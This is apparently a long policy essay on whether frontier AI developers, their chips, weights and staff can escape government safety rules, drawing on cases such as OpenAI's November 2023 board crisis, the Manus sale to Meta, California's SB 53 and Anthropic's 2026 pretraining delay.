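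Operators could help a government in ways that export controls can't. Export controls affect chips that have yet to leave, whereas an operator can record how a customer uses chips already installed abroad, check whether an AI company is keeping its commitments, and cut the company off if it isn't. But a legal claim does not guarantee control, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. The host country may object, and the operator may face two contradictory orders. If the US government used this power often, other governments would have a stronger reason to build data centres with their own operators. European governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies.

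### What can leave while the company stays

Even if a government could keep every company and chip within its borders, model weights could still be stolen or openly released. Rivals can also reproduce part of what a model does by training on its outputs.

A contract may do little to stop model weights from spreading, as an early leak showed. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Even if a government prosecutes the thief in such a case, it can't recall the copies.

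Running one copy of a stolen model still takes chips, but far fewer than training it did. A trillion weights occupy two terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, although the thief would need some more for the calculations. Horinger alone has over three thousand times that many H100-equivalents. Limits on compute therefore do little to stop a well-funded thief from running a frontier model, though they restrict how many people can use it and how quickly the thief can train a better one.

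It is also doubtful whether American law currently forbids a company from sending its own weights abroad. Redwood writes that moving the intellectual property would be illegal, but a LessWrong reader replied that weights don't seem to be under export control. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 did control the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the whole rule is no longer in force. The government could restore that control quickly, but it would have less effect on a company that had already copied its weights to data centres abroad.

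Open release means publishing the weights so that anyone can download them. It is usually legal, and the 2025 rule exempted it. A developer that publishes a model can no longer monitor its users or withdraw it. If one country restricts what its developers may release, users there may be able to download an equally capable model from another country.

Distillation doesn't require access to a model's weights. The copier sends the model many questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Companies can block suspicious accounts, but they can't hide a model's answers from all the millions of people who use it.

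Distillation transfers less than theft does. The copier must already have a good model, and it gets the original's answers but not the methods that produced them. One LessWrong reader argued that distillation lets a follower catch up but not move ahead. But the copier isn't bound by the original developer's promises, and the copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Restrictions on relocation don't affect this copying, so they keep a developer under the law more reliably than they keep its capabilities in the country.

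### OpenAI and the threat to leave California

In September 2025 OpenAI was trying to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional for-profit company, and California's attorney general was investigating whether this broke state charity law. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state if regulators obstructed the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reported that $19 billion in funding was at stake. Loizos (2025) reported in *OpenAI denies that it's weighing a 'last-ditch' California exit amid regulatory pressure* that OpenAI denied having any plans to leave.

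Moving from San Francisco to Texas is much easier than leaving the country, because no export controls apply and the company can keep using the same data centres. But moving might not have solved OpenAI's problem, because California supervises charities based elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in the state, and OpenAI's non-profit parent had built up its assets there. Moving the head office would not have removed the attorney general's claim over those assets.

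The two sides settled on 27 October 2025. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both its non-profit and its new company in California, and the attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring. The promise to stay is weak because it is subject to the boards' legal duties and to the non-profit board's ability to advance its mission. The boards could therefore decide that the mission required a move. The non-profit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a move, which gives him time to respond but no veto.

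The safety terms are more demanding. A committee of the non-profit keeps the power to halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the new company's board may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI can't end the agreement alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The agreement thus turned parts of OpenAI's safety governance that had been voluntary into terms the state can enforce in court.

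Outsiders can't tell whether the talk of leaving won OpenAI better terms. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quoted critics who thought the agreement had many gaps, so the attorney general may have conceded more than he needed to. But he could offer OpenAI permission to restructure, which it badly wanted. Regulators with nothing comparable to offer will find it harder to get safety promises.

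The threat to leave was weaker still against laws that apply to every company that does business in a state. In 2024 OpenAI opposed an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, partly because it might drive engineers and entrepreneurs away. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that leaving would make no difference, since the bill would cover any developer that did business in California. The governor vetoed the bill but gave other reasons. To escape such a law, a company has to give up its customers in the state as well as its office, and California has nearly 40 million people.

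### Manus and China

Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, left China. It became famous in March 2025 for an agent that could carry out long tasks on its own, and then raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), it closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and re-incorporated its parent company in Singapore, which helped it get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI. Fortune (2026) dates the announcement of the move to July 2025. In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion.

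Chinese officials soon began a review, pointing out that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In March 2026 they summoned two of the founders, who lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing and then forbade them to leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). On 27 April China's economic planning agency banned Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. The order was one line long (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026).

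The order gave no reasons, but lawyers have explained how it could reach a company in Singapore. China's rules on foreign investment cover indirect purchases of Chinese businesses that might affect national security. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) says officials look at where a company's technology, staff and data came from, and give less weight to where its holding company is registered. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the law firm O'Melveny, says the order referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a legal entity. It adds that export controls and data rules would not have let China undo a change of ownership. A competition case could have taken much longer and required published reasons.

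Meta complied, although according to O'Melveny the deal had closed in December and Meta had already absorbed Manus's operations. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported that Meta shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems from the start of June. In August, Manus's *A Note to Our Users* (2026) announced that the company would soon be independent again and would delete some users' data from the period since 29 December.

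The Manus case only partly supports the third view. China blocked the company's sale to Meta but did not stop its move, and Manus still operates outside China. Much of China's leverage came from the founders being in Beijing, where the state could hold them without trial. Meta also had a reason to cooperate, since companies in China bought about a tenth of its advertising in 2024. A start-up whose founders had stayed out of China, and whose buyer earned nothing there, might have completed the sale.

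The case is even weaker evidence about safety promises, because Manus was not a frontier developer and was not trying to escape a safety rule. It does show that a state can make leaving less attractive even after a company has gone, by blocking the sale or investment that made the move worthwhile. Other founders considering a move to Singapore have to take this into account. The United States can also block foreign acquisitions, through a committee that reviews them for national security risks. If a developer moved without selling itself to a foreign buyer, the US government would probably have to rely more on export controls and emergency powers.

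### From a published framework to a legal duty

Keeping developers within a government's reach is useful only if the law requires something of them. The simplest approach is to let each company decide what to promise and make it illegal to break that promise. California did this with Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026.

The law's main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons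 within 30 days.

Other parts of the law make breaches easier to discover. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about how well they are following their frameworks. They also may not retaliate against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Since slow detection makes a breach more tempting, these duties may matter as much as the fines.

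The fines are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. In the worked example, a company with a δ of 0.7 and an outside option of 8 gains about 1.3 by breaking its promise. A slightly larger fine would deter the company if it were certain to pay, but if the state catches only one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 5.3, which is over half of what the company earns in a year by keeping its promise. One advantage of a fine over punishment by rivals is that the company can't avoid it by moving its office afterwards.

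New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature first passed had fines ten times as high, and would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the company's framework said.

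Both laws combine a test for the model with a test for the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for relying mainly on the company test, for example by covering any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research or compute. Such a rule covers what a developer does before it releases anything. It also gives developers less reason to train a model just below a threshold, although a company might try to divide its spending among several legal entities.

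The first well-known complaint under California's law came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having high capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required a model at that level to have safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. It said its tests showed no such ability, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

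Before 2026, this dispute would have been only about whether OpenAI had kept its word, but now it is also about whether OpenAI broke the law. A court could therefore settle what the sentence means. But only the attorney general can bring the case, and he may hesitate to spend public money on a disputed sentence when the most he can win is a small fine. OpenAI can also rewrite the sentence, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

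### Will companies promise less?

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives other developers a reason to write their safety frameworks more cautiously. If a company can be fined for breaking a promise but not for failing to make one, its lawyers will want fewer and vaguer promises. California requires a framework to cover certain subjects but sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can comply by promising little and keeping those promises.

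Anthropic's response to the law is some evidence for this concern. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements, and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go further than the law. This kept the more ambitious policy, but separate from the document written to comply with the law. Two months later Anthropic removed the general promise to pause from the voluntary policy. The timing fits the idea that companies retreat from promises once they become enforceable, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and having a separate compliance document should have reduced the legal pressure to weaken the voluntary policy.

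A modest promise that a company has to keep may be worth more than an ambitious one that it can drop when it becomes expensive. Vague wording also puts a company at a disadvantage, because customers and evaluators can compare it with what competitors have written. Voluntary promises already carried some legal risk, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements. The new laws give companies another reason to be cautious.

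The more direct remedy is to stop letting companies choose the standard. The European Union's AI Act partly does this by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks if they sell in the EU, wherever they are based. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

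Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, describes three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much say companies would keep over their own standards. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so federal law would still let companies choose their own, apart from the government's power to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a developer could not avoid the requirement by weakening its own framework. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

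None of the three, not even the FRONTIER Act, would override stronger laws in states such as California and New York. But a power to block models is useful only if officials can recognise a dangerous one and are willing to block it, and a future administration might be no more willing than the companies. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start. Until then, the main American legal constraint on most of these decisions would still be a framework that the developer wrote for itself.

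## Can staff leave and take the work with them?

A company can't maintain a pause that its staff oppose if they can carry on the same work elsewhere and lose little by moving. Export controls can keep a developer's chips in the country, but they don't stop its researchers from joining another company there. The three views differ on what would happen. On the first, people who want to keep building would join a rival that lets them. On the second, careless companies would lose people too, because many researchers care about safety. On the third, what staff want matters less, because a team without a large supply of chips can't get far wherever it goes.

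### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 the staff of OpenAI overruled its board in five days. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission, even at investors' expense. Four of its six members had come to distrust the chief executive, Sam Altman. One of them, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had written a report on Altman at the request of other directors. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), he accused Altman in the report of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely. On Friday 17 November the four voted to dismiss Altman and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Brockman resigned the same day.

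The directors had warned almost nobody. They told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and their choice as interim chief executive, only the night before, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit. Murati told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. By Friday night the head of research and a handful of other researchers had resigned too.

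By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. On Sunday, OpenAI's directors chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, as interim chief executive instead of taking Altman back. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that the company would hire Altman and Brockman, and Microsoft promised jobs to any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

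On Monday the staff sent the board a letter saying they would leave "imminently" for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. The number of signatures grew during the day, so reports differ. Tech.co's *Microsoft Hires Sam Altman, OpenAI Workers Threaten to Follow* reported about 500 out of 700 employees. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) gave a figure of more than 700 out of 770 by early evening. A Financial Times report, carried in The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, put it at 747 out of 770 (97%) by the end of the day. Sutskever also signed, after publicly apologising for his part in the dismissal.

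The remaining directors held out at first, and the Financial Times' source said they were prepared to find out whether the employees would really leave. But on Tuesday Altman was discussing candidates for a new board with Nadella, who rejected at least one of them, and that night OpenAI announced Altman's return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Sutskever later testified that he had changed his mind, in what he called "a Hail Mary," because he feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI.

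### How real Microsoft's plan was

Much of what we know about Microsoft's side comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and accused it of betraying its charitable mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but many of the people involved had already testified under oath.

Testimony suggests that Microsoft was serious about taking in OpenAI's team. According to GeekWire, Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost at roughly $25 billion, enough to match the team's pay and unvested equity. (Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) attributes the estimate to one of OpenAI's co-founders.) Nadella would have preferred OpenAI to stay together, but he was more afraid that Altman and Brockman would start a new company or join Google or Musk's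 xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Microsoft was also one of the few employers where the staff could have carried on with much of the same work without stealing anything. It had a licence to OpenAI's technology and had built the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, written during the crisis, estimated that a new start-up would have set them back by more than a year.

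Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board and "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat to leave (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

The staff may have been less serious about the move than Microsoft was. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarises a Business Insider report in which current and former employees said they did not want to work at Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic. Wccftech reports that one former employee called the threat a bluff and that others had felt pressure to sign the letter.

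Employees who disliked the idea of working at Microsoft could still have preferred it to an OpenAI without Altman, so their threat to leave wasn't necessarily a bluff. OpenAI had become a poor place to stay if the board refused to bring him back. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged that the sale almost certainly wouldn't happen unless he returned. The 747 signatures probably overstate how many people would have left, but the board could have lost the company even if far fewer had gone.

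### Why people leave together or not at all

If one researcher threatens to resign, a company can refuse their demands and hire a replacement, but it can't replace several hundred people at once. Leaving is attractive to staff only if enough colleagues go too, however, and each person has to decide without knowing what the others will do.

A small example shows how an offer like Microsoft's changes this. Suppose staying is worth 10 to an employee if everybody stays, and less as colleagues go, because projects stall and the shares lose value. If x is the share of colleagues who leave, staying is worth 10 − 8x. Joining a start-up with those who leave is worth 4 + 4x, since a new team with few of the old members has little money and poor prospects. Leaving is then better only if

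4 + 4x > 10 − 8x,

which means that more than half of the others have to go. Nobody wants to be first, so everybody stays.

If a large employer now promises a job at matching pay to anyone who comes, leaving is worth 8 however many people do it. That is no more than the start-up would have been worth if the whole staff had joined. But an employee now gains by leaving once more than a quarter of the others have gone, because the offer removes the risk of joining a start-up that fails because too few colleagues came. If their current company also makes staying worth 3 less, for example by dismissing a chief executive on whom a share sale depends, even the first person to leave is better off, with 8 instead of 7.

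The letter also helped, because signing it was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning and everyone could see from the rising count how many colleagues might go. A company that announces an unpopular pause should therefore worry more about whether one employer could hire most of its staff than about how many of them have job offers.

### What the crisis can tell us about a pause

In the dispute at OpenAI, no director had proposed to pause training, and the staff were not defending their right to continue it. The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) quotes Shear's statement, written when he took the job, that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Sutskever's report did raise safety, however, and Murati later testified that Altman had told her, wrongly,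 that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026).

Some of the signatories had safety in mind. Rosie Campbell, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reproduces a Business Insider account of her testimony. The board was also under pressure from investors, who were considering legal action, and from Microsoft, which had its own interests to protect.

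The episode shows that a board's formal power to stop a company's work means little if most of the staff can leave together for another company that has the chips and the legal right to use the technology. We can't infer from it how many people would leave over a pause. If outside directors imposed a pause against the wishes of a popular chief executive, the result could be very similar to November 2023. Staff would have much less reason to leave if the chief executive announced the pause, explained the reasons and kept paying everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026 without a similar staff revolt, but those halts lasted only weeks.

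The host's own promises matter too. Had Microsoft been under the same pause, moving there would have gained a frustrated researcher nothing.

### Paying people to wait

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a 2023 post written soon after the crisis, applied its lesson to pauses. The post assumes that the leading companies had almost no plans for getting through a pause. A pause most affects the people who train the newest models. They tend to have high status and long-standing connections, so they can mobilise other staff, and they know things that would help a competitor. A company that expects to lose them has a strong incentive never to pause. If it pauses anyway, its staff drift to the companies that didn't, and more developers reach the dangerous stage sooner.

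The post's remedies are mostly good personnel management. A company can warn staff when a pause looks likely within a year, perhaps using an internal prediction market, and keep an up-to-date plan for who would do what. Anyone still unhappy could take paid leave for as long as the pause lasts, even if that is several years. The post also recommends a culture that honours small sacrifices, and agreements between companies to pause together.

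The most important addition, made in a reply, was that companies should pay staff in money that keeps its value, or buy back their shares before a long pause. Staff are paid partly in shares, and a long pause would sharply cut the value of those shares. The sums have since become very large. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. If a pause halved the value of a year's award, the average employee would lose $750,000, and paid leave at the normal salary wouldn't make up for it. Staff at Google DeepMind would be less exposed, because Google earns most of its money from other businesses and its share price depends less on the next model.

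Other respondents discussed what staff would do if the company stopped. One suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project to join during a pause. Another thought the switch would be easier than it sounds, because software companies reorganise all the time and many jobs would hardly change. People who maintain servers or clean data can do the same work for safety research. Moving staff this way works better at a company where safety is already a large part of the research, since a small safety team can't usefully absorb hundreds of newcomers in a week.

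According to the most sceptical reply, paying talented people not to build models would use up a company's savings while its lead disappeared. Researchers were scarce, it argued, only because few people had had access to large clusters of chips, and the shortage would end as others learned the work. AI might also eventually do the research itself, letting a careless company use compute to replace the people it couldn't hire. That possibility was speculative in 2023 but is much less so now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research. If this trend continues, a pausing company will have less to fear from staff leaving, but paying them to stay will also do less to slow its rivals, who will need them less.

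A pausing company might also ask its rivals not to hire its staff, but in the United States that would be legally risky, and a safety motive might not be a sufficient defense. In 2010 the Justice Department took action against Apple, Google and four other technology companies over agreements not to approach one another's employees, and some of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a related lawsuit by workers.

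### Contracts that keep people in place

AI researchers often move between companies. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that year that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Murati later founded Thinking Machines Lab, and in January 2026 two of her co-founders returned to OpenAI.

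California law makes it easy for staff to leave and use what they know at a competitor. Since the nineteenth century, the state has treated contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession as void, with a few exceptions. This covers non-competes, which forbid employees to join a competitor for some time after leaving, and a law in force since 2024 applies the rule wherever the employee signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. It is hard for them to stop a researcher who takes only what she remembers, but a former employer can still sue over stolen secrets. xAI did so in August 2025, when it accused an engineer of copying confidential files before he joined OpenAI.

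Britain is stricter on departing staff. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind was holding some staff to non-competes of up to a year while paying them. This is close to the paid leave the 2023 post recommended, except that employees have no choice. The delay also makes their knowledge less useful to a rival, because methods go out of date quickly.

Michigan provides unusually good evidence on how much non-competes matter. The state had banned them since 1905. In March 1985 it repealed the ban, apparently by accident, as part of a general reform of competition law. The legislature's analyses didn't mention non-competes, and a local lawyer recalled the change coming "out of the blue". Since neither inventors nor employers expected the repeal, economists can treat it as something like an experiment.

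Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, studied what happened after Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes. They followed 98,468 people who had patented before the repeal, and compared Michigan's inventors with those in ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. They counted a move whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. Excluding inventors at car companies, turnover in Michigan after the repeal was 19.8% lower than it would have been had it followed the other states. That figure comes from a January 2008 draft, but the published version (2009) also finds that non-competes reduce mobility.

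The effect was stronger for inventors with skills specific to their employer and for those in narrow technical fields. Both descriptions fit many frontier AI researchers, although the skill of training large models is useful to every competitor. Patent data leave out people who don't patent and job moves that happen between patents. The difference arose because mobility rose faster in other states, not because it fell in Michigan.

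Taken at face value, the estimate means that a company that would have lost 100 researchers loses about 80. That helps a company trying to sit out a pause, but it wouldn't have saved OpenAI's board. Employers may not want stronger rules anyway. One of the Michigan lawyers told Marx and colleagues that companies liked non-competes as a "hiring shield" until they realised they had lost a "hiring sword". An AI company short of staff has the same mixed feelings, particularly if it expects to keep working while others pause.

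### Scientists with somewhere else to go

Governments have restricted research before, and scientists have had the chance to go elsewhere. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. Scientists could still use private or state money, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for the field, leading newspapers to write of a gold rush.

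Aaron Levine surveyed stem cell scientists and a comparison group in less controversial parts of biomedicine. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the main results. Stem cell scientists who ran their own laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as their counterparts in the comparison group to have had a job offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad. About 34% of the offers to stem cell scientists of all ranks came from California, compared with 11% in the comparison group. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) adds that mobility was particularly high in states with restrictive policies.

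These are only offers, though, and most people who get one stay where they are. A fashionable field also attracts more offers whatever the law, as a reader of California Stem Cell Report pointed out at the time. Researchers later traced where stem cell scientists worked and found that changes in the law had only a minor effect on their moves, although the field did concentrate in supportive states. Meanwhile, American output of this research fell to roughly 35 to 40% below what it would otherwise have been, so a restriction can evidently slow a field without driving most of its people away.

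Leaving is easier for an AI researcher than it was for most of these scientists. Moving to Britain means uprooting a family and rebuilding a laboratory, whereas a researcher who leaves one San Francisco company for another may not have to move home. The stem cell figures are therefore more reassuring about people leaving a country with strict rules than about people leaving a company with a strict policy.

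The other case comes from Russia, where state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. Western governments worried that weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad, so they funded grants to keep them working in Russia. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) examined whether this worked by surveying more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes. Half of the scientists had received these grants.

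About a fifth of the scientists said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a talk by Ball, the figure was 12% among those with Western grants and 25% among those without. Scientists who had done weapons work were no more willing to go than the others.

The difference is large, but grants may not explain all of it. Scientists who win grants probably already have better prospects at home, and those who tell an interviewer they would consider a job in Syria may not take one. The American grant programme that Ball and Gerber were evaluating also paid for the survey, and Russia's atomic energy ministry kept them out of its institutes.

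Even so, the result supports the 2023 post's advice to give people money and worthwhile work if you want them to stay. But this would cost a company that pauses far more. A modest grant meant a great deal to a Russian physicist whose salary had collapsed, and North Korea was an unattractive place to live, whereas the company has to compete with employers who pay millions and offer the most exciting work in the field.

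### When the cautious leave

Staff can also use their freedom to leave against a company they think is careless. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 to found Anthropic (Fortune, 2023). Several colleagues went with them, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. OpenAI lost some of its best researchers and gained a competitor that recruits people by promising to be more careful. But Anthropic also became a frontier developer itself, and its rivals now use its progress as a reason to hurry.

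Most safety-motivated departures since then have been smaller. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and shortly afterwards the company disbanded its Superalignment Team, which had worked on controlling very powerful AI. Campbell testified that OpenAI had two long-term safety teams when she joined in 2021 and eventually closed both. She also testified that about half of her own team left the company instead of taking other jobs there.

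The resignations of 2026 drew more attention. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public concern afterwards. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Anthropic delayed its next model in November, but it is hard to tell whether the resignations influenced that decision.

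On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio went further in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The obvious objection is that if cautious staff follow this advice, everybody else will be left to make the decisions. The economist Albert Hirschman described the general problem in 1970. The people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, and would also have complained most effectively had they stayed.

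Whether staff should leave depends partly on what they do. A company has to slow down, at least for a while, if it loses the people who train its best models, but it may even speed up if it loses the people who test those models for danger. Most of the well-known resignations have been from the testing side. They inform the public and embarrass the company, but they take away little that it needs for its next model. Staying is more useful if managers listen, and a safety researcher whose warnings nobody acts on gives up little influence by leaving.

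Leaving can be expensive, too. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel departing employees' vested shares if they didn't promise never to criticise the company. After Vox reported this, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never enforced them. Such a penalty falls mainly on people who want to speak out, because someone who leaves quietly for a better-paid job can sign and keep their shares.

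Staff who want more caution can act together without resigning. One joint statement has the signatures of 1,386 employees, which at least shows that the concern extends well beyond the few who have left. But employees give up less by signing than by resigning, so an employer can't easily tell how many signatories would leave if it ignored them.

Staff could make the threat of leaving clearer by agreeing in advance to resign together if their company crosses a stated line. They would have to define the line precisely enough that the company couldn't evade it, and set it early enough that leaving would still make a difference. Many would risk losing unvested shares worth millions, and those on work visas might have to leave the country. An ordinary union would not solve the problem, because American law obliges employers to bargain over pay and working conditions but generally not over business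 strategy.

In 2023 the staff had one simple demand and a rich company that promised to hire them and match their pay. Researchers who want their company to slow down have no equivalent. A non-profit could hire a few dozen of them at lower salaries. A more careful developer could afford to offer them all jobs, but the several hundred extra people could then speed up its own AI development.

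## How quickly do unrestrained rivals make up for one party's delay?

Rivals can catch up with a developer that has paused by hiring its researchers, doing their own research, or learning from models the developer has already built. How much of the delay they offset depends on how long the pause lasts and how far behind they are.

Suppose the leading developer stops for D months, and its closest unrestrained rival needs T months to reach the point where the leader stopped. If the rival then advances as fast as the leader would have, the world gets the next advance T months late instead of D. Displacement, the share of the delay that others cancel, is therefore

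1 − T/D

if D is longer than T, and zero otherwise. If the rival needs three months to catch up, a six-week delay loses none of its effect, whereas a one-year halt loses three-quarters. So a leader can often afford a short delay even when a long one would achieve little more.

### What Anthropic stopped and what it continued

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January because it had decided that the next generation of models needed better weight security and better alignment (how reliably they act as people intend) than it had achieved so far. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

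EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay applies to pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research and development. The company could therefore keep improving models it had already pretrained and looking for better methods to use in January.

Anthropic also restricted the use of finished models. It paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable ones. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei describing these as "costly delays".

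Anthropic's staff changes may slow it for longer than the training delay does. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved indefinitely from teams that build and run models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much difference the training delay made. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post about it, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that faking such a public pause would probably provoke a whistleblower. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could answer the question if they saw the original schedule.

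Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research is meant to address recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Safety, security and alignment work may continue during the wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental, which leaves Anthropic free to drop it. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

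According to Nolan, Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders expected Anthropic to lose its place at the frontier because of the delay.

### From weeks of waiting to days of delay

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated what these measures would achieve. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives results for two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the best people at AI research and fully automates it. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

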